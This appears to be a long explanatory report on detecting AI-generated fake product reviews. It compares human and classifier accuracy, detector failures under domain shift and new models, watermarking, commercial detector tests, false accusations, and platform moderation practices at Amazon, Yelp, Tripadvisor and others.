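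Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on Amazon and Yelp reviews. They gave it a real review as a starting point and used a BERT classifier to discard any output whose sentiment didn't match the original. An attacker could do the same with freely available tools. Eighty volunteers read sets of four reviews, one real and three generated, and picked the one they thought was real. When the fine-tuned model wrote the fakes, they were right 25.9% of the time on Amazon reviews and 28.3% on Yelp reviews, compared with 25% for guessing. The volunteers also rated the generated Amazon reviews as slightly more fluent than the real ones, so fluency was unlikely to help them spot the fakes.

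The researchers reported the detectors' results as an *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses generated reviews as often as it wrongly flags human ones. Random guessing would give 50%, and lower is better. Grover, which was designed for news, scored 40.7%. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2, a RoBERTa model, scored 23.5%, and combining detectors lowered the rate to 22.5%.

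Picking one review out of four and judging one review at a time are different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly. If a detector's scores for real and generated reviews follow two normal curves of equal width, an equal error rate of 22.5% roughly corresponds to picking the real review out of four about 70% of the time, well above the volunteers' rate. But this is weak evidence about supervised classifiers, because the detectors had mostly been trained on other kinds of text, and the researchers used only 360 reviews per site to train the program that combined them. Adelani and colleagues considered the results far from perfect.

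The clearest evidence that classifiers beat people at detecting generated reviews, and the basis for most claims that they do, comes from *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products* (2022). Salminen, Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish 20,216 human reviews from the same number generated by GPT-2. *Mitigating Human and Computer Opinion Fraud via Contrastive Learning* (2023), which used the result as a benchmark, reports that the classifier was 96% accurate, while people recruited online did not do significantly better than chance.

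The result is strong, but it covers only one generator. The classifier learned from GPT-2 reviews and was then tested on other GPT-2 reviews mixed with an equal number of human ones. If it was 96% accurate on both human and generated reviews, then on a site where 2% of reviews were generated, people would have written about two in three of the reviews it flagged.

Later work on the same dataset also needs careful reading. *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features* (2025) describes a system that exceeded its target of 95% accuracy. But before splitting the data into training and test sets, its developers removed examples whose nearest neighbours carry the opposite label, which cut the dataset from 40,432 reviews to 21,905. The removed reviews tend to be the hardest to classify, and removing them from the test set too makes the test easier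 than moderation in a shop, which can't discard ambiguous reviews first.

The generators in all four comparisons are now obsolete. The human result still holds for newer models, since Meng's participants did no better against ChatGPT o1 than earlier volunteers did against GPT-2. But Meng and colleagues didn't train a classifier on o1's reviews, so their experiment can't show whether classifiers still outperform people. A proper repeat would test readers and a classifier on the same short reviews by a current model, after training the classifier on a few thousand other reviews by that model. The classifier would very probably beat 50.8%, but it is much less certain to come near 96%, particularly if the prompt asked for typing errors and varied lengths.

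### How weak signals add up

Readers judge a review by whether its story makes sense and whether a customer might have written it. A trained classifier adds up many small statistical differences in word choice, variety and punctuation, none of which would be suspicious on its own.

Suppose that 28% of the words in human reviews fall outside the 500 most common words in English, compared with 20% in generated reviews. The 20% is close to what Ippolito and colleagues found for GPT-2 with top-*k* sampling, which put up to 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens. Human text needed at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share. The 28% is invented, chosen to make the gap modest.

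A program that knows both percentages can count the uncommon words in a review and decide which source makes that count more likely. If the two sources are equally common and each word is an independent draw, it does this well:

| Words in the review | Average uncommon words, human | Average uncommon words, generated | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 50 | 14 | 10 | 75% |
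| 200 | 56 | 40 | 91% |

For a 50-word review, the best rule is to flag it as machine-generated if it has 11 uncommon words or fewer. Nobody reading a kettle review would notice that it had 10 such words instead of 14, and few people would know which number was normal. Each sentence could make sense. The rule also flags people who write in plain words, so a program using it is still wrong a quarter of the time.

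Real classifiers use many signals. With four independent signals, each as strong as this one, a 50-word review would provide about as much evidence as 200 words do in the table. The gain is smaller in practice because signals overlap. For example, a text that repeats itself also tends to use common words. Combining signals can still help a classifier do well on reviews too short to contain an obvious giveaway.

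Ippolito and colleagues tested the idea by generating text from one version of GPT-2 in three ways. One set used top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40. Another used *nucleus sampling*, which keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.96. The third let the model choose any token in its vocabulary. The passages were web text of 192 tokens rather than reviews. The human judges were university students who first worked through ten examples as a group, because workers on Mechanical Turk had scored only around 50%.

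| How GPT-2 chose its words | Fine-tuned BERT | Word counts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-*k*, *k* = 40 | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus, total 0.96 | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Any token | 79% | 59% | 71% |

Text generated with top-*k* sampling was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for the classifiers. Top-*k* sampling stops the model from choosing the odd word that ruins a sentence, so the text reads smoothly, but it also leaves the lopsided word frequencies of the toy example. When the model could choose rarer words, the frequencies looked more human, but the mistakes were easier to spot. For example, one passage that BERT had accepted as human called Atlanta the information hub "of the nation's capital", and students caught it.

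The gap between machine and human judges depends on how the text was sampled. BERT beat the students by 24 points on top-*k* text but by only 4 on nucleus text, where the students easily beat the word-count classifier. The best individual students scored 85% or more. BERT beat the word-count classifier by 9 to 21 points, and this advantage must come from patterns that involve word order and context.

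Gârbacea and colleagues found the same reversal in Amazon reviews. The generators that people found hardest to spot were generally the easiest for classifiers to catch, and vice versa. Temperature alone could produce much of this effect. Their best classifier caught 99% of one network's reviews at a temperature of 0.5, but only 48% at 1.0. Another generator's reviews repeatedly expressed love for the characters and the story in slightly different words, and the classifier caught every one. A shopper who reads one such review has no reason to doubt it, because plenty of real customers write exactly that, but the similarity across thousands of them reveals that they were generated.

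The amount of practice matters as much as the kind of evidence. The classifiers in that study could learn from about 255,000 generated reviews, while each worker saw ten and was not told which ones were generated. At 12 seconds a review, the time Meng's participants had, a person would need 850 hours to read 255,000 reviews and would then have to remember how often each phrase had appeared.

A similar gap appears when no language model is involved. *Illusions of truth* describes an automated tool that used psychological and linguistic cues to identify deceptive reviews, drawing on texts from an experiment with 1,041 people. The tool was 81% accurate, while 407 consumers were right 57% of the time, even after researchers told them what to look for. Classifiers may therefore beat people on generated reviews partly because people are generally bad at judging short texts by strangers.

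Current chat models probably still have some version of the weakness that top-*k* sampling gave GPT-2. Training on human ratings should remove the mistakes that readers notice, but it doesn't directly reward a model for matching the word frequencies of real customers. Experienced readers have spotted some of the resulting habits in articles, such as favoured phrases and recurring names, and there are presumably many more that are too faint for anyone to identify.

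### Why a prompted chat model fails where a trained one succeeds

The seven chat models that Meng and colleagues tested in 2025 detected about 9% of generated reviews. Chat models are themselves large statistical models of language, but asking one whether a review was generated probably doesn't make it use its statistics in the right way.

A chat model asked whether a human or an AI wrote a review continues the text with whichever answer its training makes most likely. It has not been trained to classify labelled reviews, so it relies on what it has absorbed about how machine writing looks, and much of that comes from people's descriptions. If people think that typos and chatty memories are signs of a human writer, the model is likely to give answers that match. Meng's prompt had asked for both, so the generated reviews contained features that would mislead such a model.

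The model computes a probability for each token as it processes the review, but it doesn't calculate its verdict from those probabilities. Their total alone wouldn't be enough for a verdict anyway. Ippolito and colleagues tested a detector that used only the total probability GPT-2 assigned to a passage, and flagged the passage if that total was closer to the average for generated text than to the average for human text. It was right 61 to 65% of the time on text from the same model. Fine-tuned BERT, which had learned to weigh many patterns, was right 79 to 88% of the time.

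A prompted model also has no threshold set using real examples. In Meng's test, one model flagged nothing, while another flagged most of the human reviews. If a trained classifier made either mistake, a developer could shift its threshold until the two kinds of error balanced. With a chat model, the developer can only try rewording the question or add some labelled reviews to the prompt, which is already a step towards training.

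Chat models can get better at this task. Desai and colleagues found that the best ones in 2026 could identify the source of longer documents very accurately from a simple prompt. One plausible reason is that their training data now include a great deal of text that people have openly identified as chatbot output, which would give them some of the labelled practice that earlier models lacked. For 30-word reviews, developers can provide that practice directly by fine-tuning a chat model on labelled reviews, as they would RoBERTa, which makes it a supervised classifier.

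## Where detectors fail

Most of the evidence that classifiers beat people comes from tests on texts much like the classifier's training examples, often from the same generator. Moderators can't choose what people post, so a detector in use may have to classify texts unlike those it was trained on. Researchers call this difference *domain shift*, and a large enough shift can make a nearly perfect detector useless.

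### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach measured this effect on reviews in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (2026). They had a model reduce pre-2018 Google reviews of local businesses to a sentence or two each, then gave the summaries to six chat models, which wrote 78,724 new reviews. The prompts varied the rating and the tone, and some asked for spelling mistakes. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on 70% of the collection, together with human reviews, and it scored an F1 of 0.9998 on held-out reviews.

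The same detector had a macro-averaged F1 of only 0.30 on Reddit posts, 0.36 on news and 0.41 on film reviews, all from RAID, a public benchmark of human and generated text. Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 for finding generated text and the F1 for finding human text.

A detector can also fail by flagging human-written text. A RoBERTa detector trained on RAID's news articles scored 0.997 on other news but flagged every one of the Google reviews as generated, including those by real customers.

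The detector trained on Google reviews performed much better on text from new models. It scored above 0.99 on reviews written from the same prompt templates by three models whose text was not in its training data, even when the subject changed from local businesses to health apps. Schäfer and colleagues concluded that the kind of text seems to matter more than the model that wrote it.

Their scores for each model complicate this conclusion but are easy to misread. The researchers report a score of about 0.5 for human reviews and wrongly interpret it to mean that the detector misclassified half of them. A detector that did so could not score 0.9998 overall. The researchers probably computed a macro-averaged F1 on texts from a single class. If a set contains only human texts and the detector classifies a share *r* of them correctly, the F1 for human text is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The F1 for generated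 text is 0 if the detector wrongly flags even one text, because the set contains no generated text. The mean of the two is therefore *r*/(1 + *r*), which is just under 0.5 when the detector classifies nearly every text correctly.

If this explanation is correct, the scores can be converted into shares of correct verdicts. On RAID's news articles, the detector trained on Google reviews would have caught 98 or 99% of the articles by ChatGPT and GPT-4, but only 8% of those by GPT-2. Much of the collapse on news would then come from RAID's older models, which were not tuned for chat, and less from the change of subject. The kind of text still matters, because the detector would have caught only about 72% of the Reddit posts by ChatGPT and GPT-4. It would also have wrongly flagged about 10% of the human-written news articles.

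More varied training data largely solves the problem. When Schäfer and colleagues trained one detector on all four kinds of text, it scored above 0.95 on each of them. But a platform can do this only for kinds of text for which it already has many reliably labeled examples.

### New models

A detector can fail even when the kind of text stays the same. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 abstracts published in PNAS before ChatGPT existed. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each abstract, then fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors on different sets of rewrites. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts.

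A detector typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites when tested on text from the same model version it was trained on. When a new model comes out, however, a detector's developer usually has examples only from earlier ones. Detectors trained on the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 new versions, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an *open-weight* model from Meta, which anyone can download and run.

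These were the two versions whose word frequencies differed most from those of their predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, the more the word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one version did on the other. Detectors can also fail on models older than the ones they were trained on. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, which matters because people who post generated reviews don't all switch to the newest model.

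Schäfer's detector probably did well on unseen models because their output was similar in style to that of the models it was trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors also worked well on most new versions. Detectors can fail when a new model's output differs sharply from that of earlier ones, which happens occasionally. A developer can find these cases only by collecting samples from each new model.

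Training on every model doesn't fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added false flags. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

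The 96% accuracy that Salminen and colleagues reported on GPT-2 reviews is weak evidence of how well detectors work on reviews by today's models. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested an open-source RoBERTa detector, trained on GPT-2 output, on text from four 2025 models. Even with a threshold chosen to suit the sample, it missed between a quarter and a half of the generated Amazon reviews and wrongly flagged 31% of the human ones.

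### Very short reviews

The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged 30 words, and one in ten had fewer than four. A customer and a chatbot can both write "Works great, thanks", and no detector can tell from the text which of them wrote it.

Shorter texts give a detector less evidence. In the earlier example, uncommon words make up 28% of human text and 20% of generated text. A program given both percentages is right 91% of the time on 200 words, but only 70% of the time on 30 words and 57% on four.

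Real detectors use more signals and do better. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on passages of under 50 words. On Amazon reviews, Pangram missed at most 1.5% of the generated ones and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human ones. GPTZero, a rival commercial detector, missed between 1.5% and 13.4%, depending on the model that generated the reviews, and wrongly flagged 3%. A third detector, Originality.ai, rejected some passages as too short to judge.

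These results count against Lerman and colleagues' 2026 view that there is still no conclusive evidence that textual markers can identify generated reviews. But the researchers tested only 160 short passages per model, across several genres, and chose each detector's threshold to maximise its performance on their own texts. They also didn't use a prompt like Meng's, which asked for typing errors and half-remembered personal stories.

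### Text that is partly human

A detector has to label the kettle review from the first section, which a buyer drafted and a chatbot polished, as either human or generated, and developers and researchers disagree on which is right. Desai and colleagues point out that many benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model as generated, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram applies that label only when the changes pass a threshold. The same verdict can therefore be an error under one definition and correct under the other.

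Even under a single definition, mixed text is harder to detect. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in Desai's smaller test, recognised 96.5% of the texts that came entirely from a model but only 81% of those in which a model had worded a person's ideas.

Detectors have the same difficulty with academic writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested trained classifiers on peer reviews, using a model the classifiers had not seen in training. Some classifiers missed the generated reviews, while others flagged human reviews that a model had only polished.

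The detector in *PeerReveal* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) looks at a peer review's content as well as its wording. It compares the review's claims with those that models make when they review the same paper, on the theory that a person who used AI only for rewriting will still have formed their own judgement. Training on harder examples raised its macro-F1 from 70.5% to 82.4%. A shop could in principle compare a product review's claims with the product listing, since a seller's chatbot often has nothing else to work from. But an honest buyer's review of a simple product may make much the same claims.

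Some people alter generated text to get it past a detector. Rewriting moves the word choices away from the patterns the detector learned, so it tends to lower recall, but the effect varies widely. Jabarian and Imas ran generated passages through a commercial service that promises to disguise them. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres.

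*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reported much worse results for Pangram and GPTZero, which each caught fewer than 4% of generated abstracts that had been disguised. Yet Pangram flagged 64–80% of human abstracts that a model had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. An author who used a model to fix grammar would have been more likely to be flagged than one who disguised a generated abstract.

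### What the mathematics allows

Better training can't remove every limit on detection. Suppose human texts follow one probability distribution and a model's texts follow another. The *total variation distance* between them, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. For one word from the earlier example, TV is ½(|0.28 − 0.20| + |0.72 − 0.80|), or 0.08.

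TV is also the largest difference in probability that the two distributions can give to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its recall *r* and its false positive rate *f* must satisfy

*r* ≤ *f* + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to limit a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random generated text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Plotting the highest possible recall against every false positive rate and taking the area under the line gives

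AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For the single word, the limit is 0.58. For 30 words of the same example, the total variation distance (TV) is about 0.39, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human reviews can catch at most 40% of generated ones. This limit applies to any method, even one that knows both distributions exactly. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) expresses the same point as a minimum error rate, which is ½(1 − TV) when half the texts are generated. As the distributions converge, this minimum rises to one half, the same as guessing.

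Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better models would imitate human writing more closely, and they estimated that larger versions of GPT-2 produced text closer to web text. But nobody can estimate probabilities for every possible text, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups of tokens, which hides most differences in word choice. They also studied models trained only to predict text, before developers began tuning them to please users.

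So far, machine text has improved without converging with human writing. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found text from two chat models to be significantly more predictable than human writing, and attributed this to training that favours fluent, likely wording. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram's latest detector caught 97% of fully generated texts in 2026. The mathematics describes what would happen if the gap closed, but developers have had little reason to close it.

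Even a small difference between human and machine text can be enough for detection if the detector has more text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector may have many samples from the same source, such as all the posts of one account. If the samples are independent and the two distributions differ, the total variation distance between *n* human samples and *n* machine samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance requires about four times as many samples.

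Twenty 30-word reviews would give a detector 600 words to analyze, which is one reason platforms look at whole accounts. But combining reviews this way works only if they all have the same source, which is not the case when an account holder writes some and generates others.

### Likelihood-based detectors and watermarks

Some detectors avoid the problem of training data by using a language model to measure how likely a text is, instead of training on labelled texts. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many slightly altered copies of a passage and checks whether they are less probable under the model than the original. A model's own text tends to be near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely, whereas changes to human text can make it more or less likely. Binoculars uses two models and compares how improbable the text is under one with how improbable the other's predictions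 are under that same model. This corrects for topics where any writer would use unusual words.

Such methods should in principle work on a new model from the day it comes out, but DetectGPT works best with access to the model that wrote the text, which companies seldom give. Nakajima and Mizuno tested four public detectors on the rewritten PNAS abstracts, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT (a quicker successor to DetectGPT). The detectors missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every version.

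A *watermark* makes detection easier by changing how the model writes. In one well-known scheme, the sampling routine uses the preceding text and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before it picks each token, then favours green ones. Readers notice nothing, but a program with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, human text of *n* tokens will contain about *n*/2 of them by chance, and the excess is

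*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (½√*n*)

where *g* is the number of green tokens. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 5.7, and fewer than one human text in ten million would reach that count. A 30-word review has about 40 tokens, and if 28 of them are green, the same proportion, *z* is only 2.5. About 0.8% of human reviews would score that high. Google's SynthID-Text, which marks text from its Gemini models, also steers the choice of tokens in a pattern that a detector with the key can test for.

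Watermarks have the advantage that the chance of a false flag depends on the random lists, not on the writer's style. But the sampling routine adds the mark, and that routine runs on the company's computers only when people use its service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs the routine themselves and need not include a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues note that watermarks can prevent misuse only if all the major generators use them. A seller who wants a three-sentence thermometer review doesn't need the most capable model, so they lose little by using one without a watermark.

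### Commercial detectors under independent test

Independent researchers tested the main commercial detectors several times in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, collected 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. Three leading models then wrote passages on similar topics, some from a basic prompt and others by imitating an author's style from five samples.

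| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Generated texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, Amazon reviews | Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| | Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% |
| | GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% |
| Epoch AI, blogs, fiction and science | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0% from a basic prompt, 10% in an author's style |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% and 11% |
| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | Under 1% and 18% |
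| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | Pangram | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the model |

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and caught all the generated ones. Pangram has the best record overall, but the table shows that its results vary widely with the test. Across the tests by Epoch AI and by Nakajima and Mizuno, the same version of its detector caught every text from a basic prompt but missed four in five of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

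The difference probably comes from the task. A model that writes from a short prompt chooses both the content and the wording, while one that rewrites an abstract has to keep a human author's facts and technical terms. A fake review generated from a product listing is closer to the first case, and an honest customer's review polished by a model is closer to the second. If the pattern carries over to reviews, which nobody has tested directly, the detector would miss polished honest reviews more often than fake ones, which is better for a moderator than the reverse.

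Detectors can find similar overall shares of generated text and still disagree about individual texts. In their newspaper study, Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as generated and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as generated. If, for illustration, 5% of all articles belonged to the first group and the rest to the second, GPTZero would flag about 5.8% of the total, close to Pangram's share, but about a third of the flagged articles would be ones that Pangram had labelled as human. An estimate for newspapers as a whole may therefore be roughly right even if the label on a particular article is wrong.

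General chat models now match specially trained detectors on documents of several hundred words, though the detectors were clearly better in 2025 and may still be better on 30-word reviews. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon did as well as Pangram's latest detector, apart from a single wrong flag. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the result hardly favors the company, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was also competitive and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price.

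### A million reviews

An error rate that looks negligible in a test can produce thousands of false flags on a large platform. Suppose a shop receives a million reviews and 3% are generated, the share Spero estimated for Amazon's front pages. That makes 30,000 generated reviews and 970,000 human ones.

| Judge | Generated reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate | 28,500 | 9,700 | 75% |
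| Detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate | 28,500 | 970 | 97% |
| People like Meng's participants (35.8% and 34.2%) | 10,740 | 331,740 | 3% |

The first detector is wrong about one flag in four, and deleting everything it flagged would remove the reviews of 9,700 people who wrote their own. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% would improve precision far more than raising recall to 100%, which would only lift it from 74.6% to 75.6%. Human judges again do no better than chance, and would flag the reviews of a third of all customers.

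False flags also accumulate for the most active reviewers. At a false positive rate of 1%, a customer with 50 genuine reviews would have about a 40% chance of at least one being flagged, if the errors were independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this effect among university applicants, who submit several essays each. In the same study, GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted verdicts with lower confidence.

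The false positive rate to use in this calculation is uncertain. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives 0.004% for English product reviews, or about 39 false flags in the example. Jabarian and Imas measured 0.5% on Amazon reviews, which would mean 4,850. But their sample had only 200 human Amazon reviews, so that rate reflects one false flag, and they had set the threshold very low to suit the sample. Confirming Pangram's rate of one in 25,000 with reasonable confidence would take about 75,000 reviews known to be written by humans, with no false flags.

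Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, then choose the detector that catches the most generated text within that limit. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its recall. This is a sensible way to buy a detector if buyers test it on their own reviews and repeat the test when new models appear.

### False accusations and non-native writers

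Schools and publishers already act on detector results. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened every submission to one of its tracks with Pangram's detector and rejected 178 without review, 18.4% of the total. If all the other submissions were written by humans, NeurIPS would probably have wrongly rejected none at a false positive rate of 0.02% and about eight at a rate of 1%.

An accusation of using AI can do harm even without a detector. In May 2026 critics accused a contender for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked. The author was cleared of misconduct and went on to win the overall prize. Desai and colleagues think that asking Claude would have worked a few months later, but even an accurate tool gives an accused writer nothing that would convince a sceptic.

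The best-known evidence of unfairness concerns people who write in English as a second language. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English students in a 2023 study. OpenAI has said it held back a detection tool partly because of the possible effect on such students. A plausible cause of the bias is that learners tend to use common words and simple constructions, which a detector will flag if it treats predictable text as machine-written.

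That finding is now weaker evidence about the leading products, which have changed a great deal since 2023. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 PNAS abstracts, so its false positive rate can't have been high for any large group of authors. If non-native writers wrote a tenth of the abstracts, including the flagged one, the rate for them would still be only 0.2%. Epoch AI's test supports the same conclusion, since neither Pangram nor GPTZero misclassified any human text in it.

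But the early studies raised concerns about different writers. Abstracts in PNAS have been through an editorial process, and Epoch AI chose well-known authors. Nakajima and Mizuno, whose own abstracts produced the single false flag, still list non-native writers among those detectors may flag more often. A convincing rebuttal would need a large set of short, unedited texts written by learners of English before 2022, and none of these tests used one.

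Detectors can also be unfair in a way that a lower false positive rate won't fix. People who are unsure of their English have the most reason to ask a chatbot to correct it. A customer in Lisbon might describe a faulty vacuum cleaner in rough English and post the chatbot's fluent version. The review is genuine, but a detector that flags it is correct, because the model chose the words. If the shop removes everything the detector flags, the complaint is lost.

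## How platforms moderate reviews and news

A shop that deleted every review its detector flagged would lose the Lisbon customer's genuine complaint about the vacuum cleaner along with many of the fakes. Large review platforms can do better because they have account data that an outside detector lacks. Most of them check who may post, then examine the review's text and the account's behavior, and pass doubtful cases to human investigators.

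### Who may post

Under Amazon's *Community Guidelines*, customers can post a review or star rating only if they have spent $50 on Amazon.com by credit or debit card in the past 12 months. Promotional discounts don't count towards the total. Someone who wants 100 accounts has to buy $5,000 worth of goods, which should put off most operators of throwaway accounts. The rule doesn't stop the recruits in the Facebook groups, because sellers chose them for their history of shopping and reviewing.

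Platforms differ in who can post reviews. Trustpilot (2024), in a submission to the Australian Treasury, described its service as "open to everybody", while some hotel booking sites accept reviews only from people who booked through them. An open platform receives reviews from customers who paid cash or whose order never arrived, but also from people who were never customers, so it depends more heavily on checks after reviews are submitted.

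### Wording and behaviour

Amazon's software examines each review before it appears. Most go up at once, according to Amazon. The company blocks reviews that the software identifies as fake with high confidence, and investigators look for more evidence on those that are only suspicious. Tripadvisor uses a similar process. In 2024 its software passed 87.8% of reviews, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9% to moderators (Tripadvisor, 2025).

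Checks on wording catch abuse, adverts, gibberish and sentences copied from other reviews, and a detector can estimate whether a model wrote the text. But language models have made wording less useful as evidence of fraud, because sellers no longer need to copy reviews or post clumsy English, and many honest customers now post generated text too.

Suppose that 10% of a site's reviews are fake and a detector flags 60% of them. If it also flags 3% of genuine reviews because their writers used a chatbot, then out of 1,000 reviews it flags 60 fakes and 27 genuine ones, so about 69% of the flagged reviews are fake. If the share of genuine reviews flagged for this reason rises to 20%, the detector flags 180 genuine reviews along with the 60 fakes, and only 25% of the flagged reviews are fake. The detector still recognises generated text as well as before, but a flag is weaker evidence of fraud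 because more genuine reviewers use chatbots.

Now suppose that 30% of the fakes, but only 0.1% of genuine reviews, come from accounts linked to a known review broker. Among the same 1,000 reviews, a check for these links flags 30 fakes and about one genuine review, so 97% of the reviews it flags are fake. That figure doesn't change if honest customers start using chatbots to write their reviews. The proportions are illustrative, but they show why platforms now have reason to rely more on behaviour than on wording. However, the check on accounts misses 70% of the fakes.

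Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) lists sign-in patterns, review history and relations between accounts among the signals its software examines. The software also maps connections across accounts, listings and transactions, which can expose a small pool of paid reviewers much as shared reviewers did in the Alma Economics study. Amazon also has sign-in data that outsiders lack, which could show, for example, that four of those reviewers used the same phone.

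Timing is another signal. If a locksmith receives two reviews a day on average, and customers post independently, the chance of ten or more in one day is about 0.005%, or roughly one day in 59 years. A platform that lists a million such businesses would still see about 46 such days every day by chance, so a burst is a reason to look further but doesn't prove fraud. Real events also cause bursts. Yelp reported that viral social media posts led to three-quarters of the alerts it placed on business pages in 2025 for unusual activity or public attention. Many of the people posting had never been customers, though they posted on their own initiative and without pay.

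Links between accounts can mislead as well. Yelp placed 363 alerts on businesses after it detected many suspicious positive reviews from a single internet address, or reviews from people with possible ties to groups that trade them. But thirty reviews from a hotel's address could come from the owner writing them all at the front desk or from thirty guests using the wifi. Conversely, a recruited reviewer who buys one thermometer with her own card, on her own phone, at a time of her choosing, leaves almost no trace, and the seller refunds her through PayPal, where Amazon can't see it.

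Sherry He, one of the researchers who studied the Facebook groups, told ABC News that platforms should focus on the behaviour of bad actors instead of discouraging legitimate users from using AI tools. Under that approach, generated text is still worth a closer look when it comes from a suspicious account, such as a week-old one that has reviewed five garage door companies, but it means little from a long-standing account with varied purchases.

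### Investigators, penalties and appeals

Readers who see only the text of a review do no better than chance at spotting fakes, but a platform's investigators can also see the account's history, its connections and any complaints about it. They can look outside the platform too. Yelp's staff infiltrate online groups where people trade reviews, and in 2025 the company sent more than 1,020 reports about such content to other platforms, which acted on 60% of them. Amazon asks customers to report offers of refunds for reviews, which is one of the few ways it can learn about payments made elsewhere.

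Some review fraud can be found only by investigating the circumstances. Reviews by owners, staff and others connected to a business were Tripadvisor's largest category of fraud in 2024, at 54% of the fraud it found. Tripadvisor also linked 360,000 removed reviews to schemes in which businesses reward employees for positive reviews. A waiter in such a scheme may persuade happy diners to post, in which case the diner, the meal and the wording are all real. Only the reward breaks the rules, and no detector could find that in one review.

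Platforms penalise businesses as well as deleting reviews. Tripadvisor lowers an offender's ranking for a year and puts a red badge on the listings of repeat offenders, its head of trust and safety, Becky Foley, told CNBC. When Google Maps detects a sudden spike in spam, it removes the fake reviews, pauses new ones and shows visitors a banner explaining why (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*). The pause stops an attack quickly but also blocks reviews from genuine customers until Google lifts it.

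Yelp mostly demotes doubtful reviews. Its software recommended about 70% of the 22 million reviews that users posted in 2025 and did not recommend 17%. Visitors can still read the reviews that were not recommended on a separate page, but these don't count towards the business's star rating. Demotion does less damage than deletion when the software is wrong. Yelp does not let employees override the software for individual businesses, which protects against favouritism but also means that no employee can reverse a wrong demotion.

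A customer whose review Amazon rejects for breaking its guidelines can't review that product again. The guidelines include instructions for reporting other people's reviews but none for contesting a removal. Appeals would help most where the accused can produce evidence, such as a receipt showing that they bought the product. A customer accused of using a chatbot has no comparable evidence.

### What the removal figures measure

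The companies publish their own figures. Press reports of Trustpilot's figures include Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) and NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026).

| Platform and year | Reviews received | What the company removed, blocked or demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million as fake (11%), 91% of them automatically |
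| Amazon, 2025 | From tens of millions of customers | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes |
| Google Maps, 2025 | Over 1 billion published | 292 million for breaking any of its policies |
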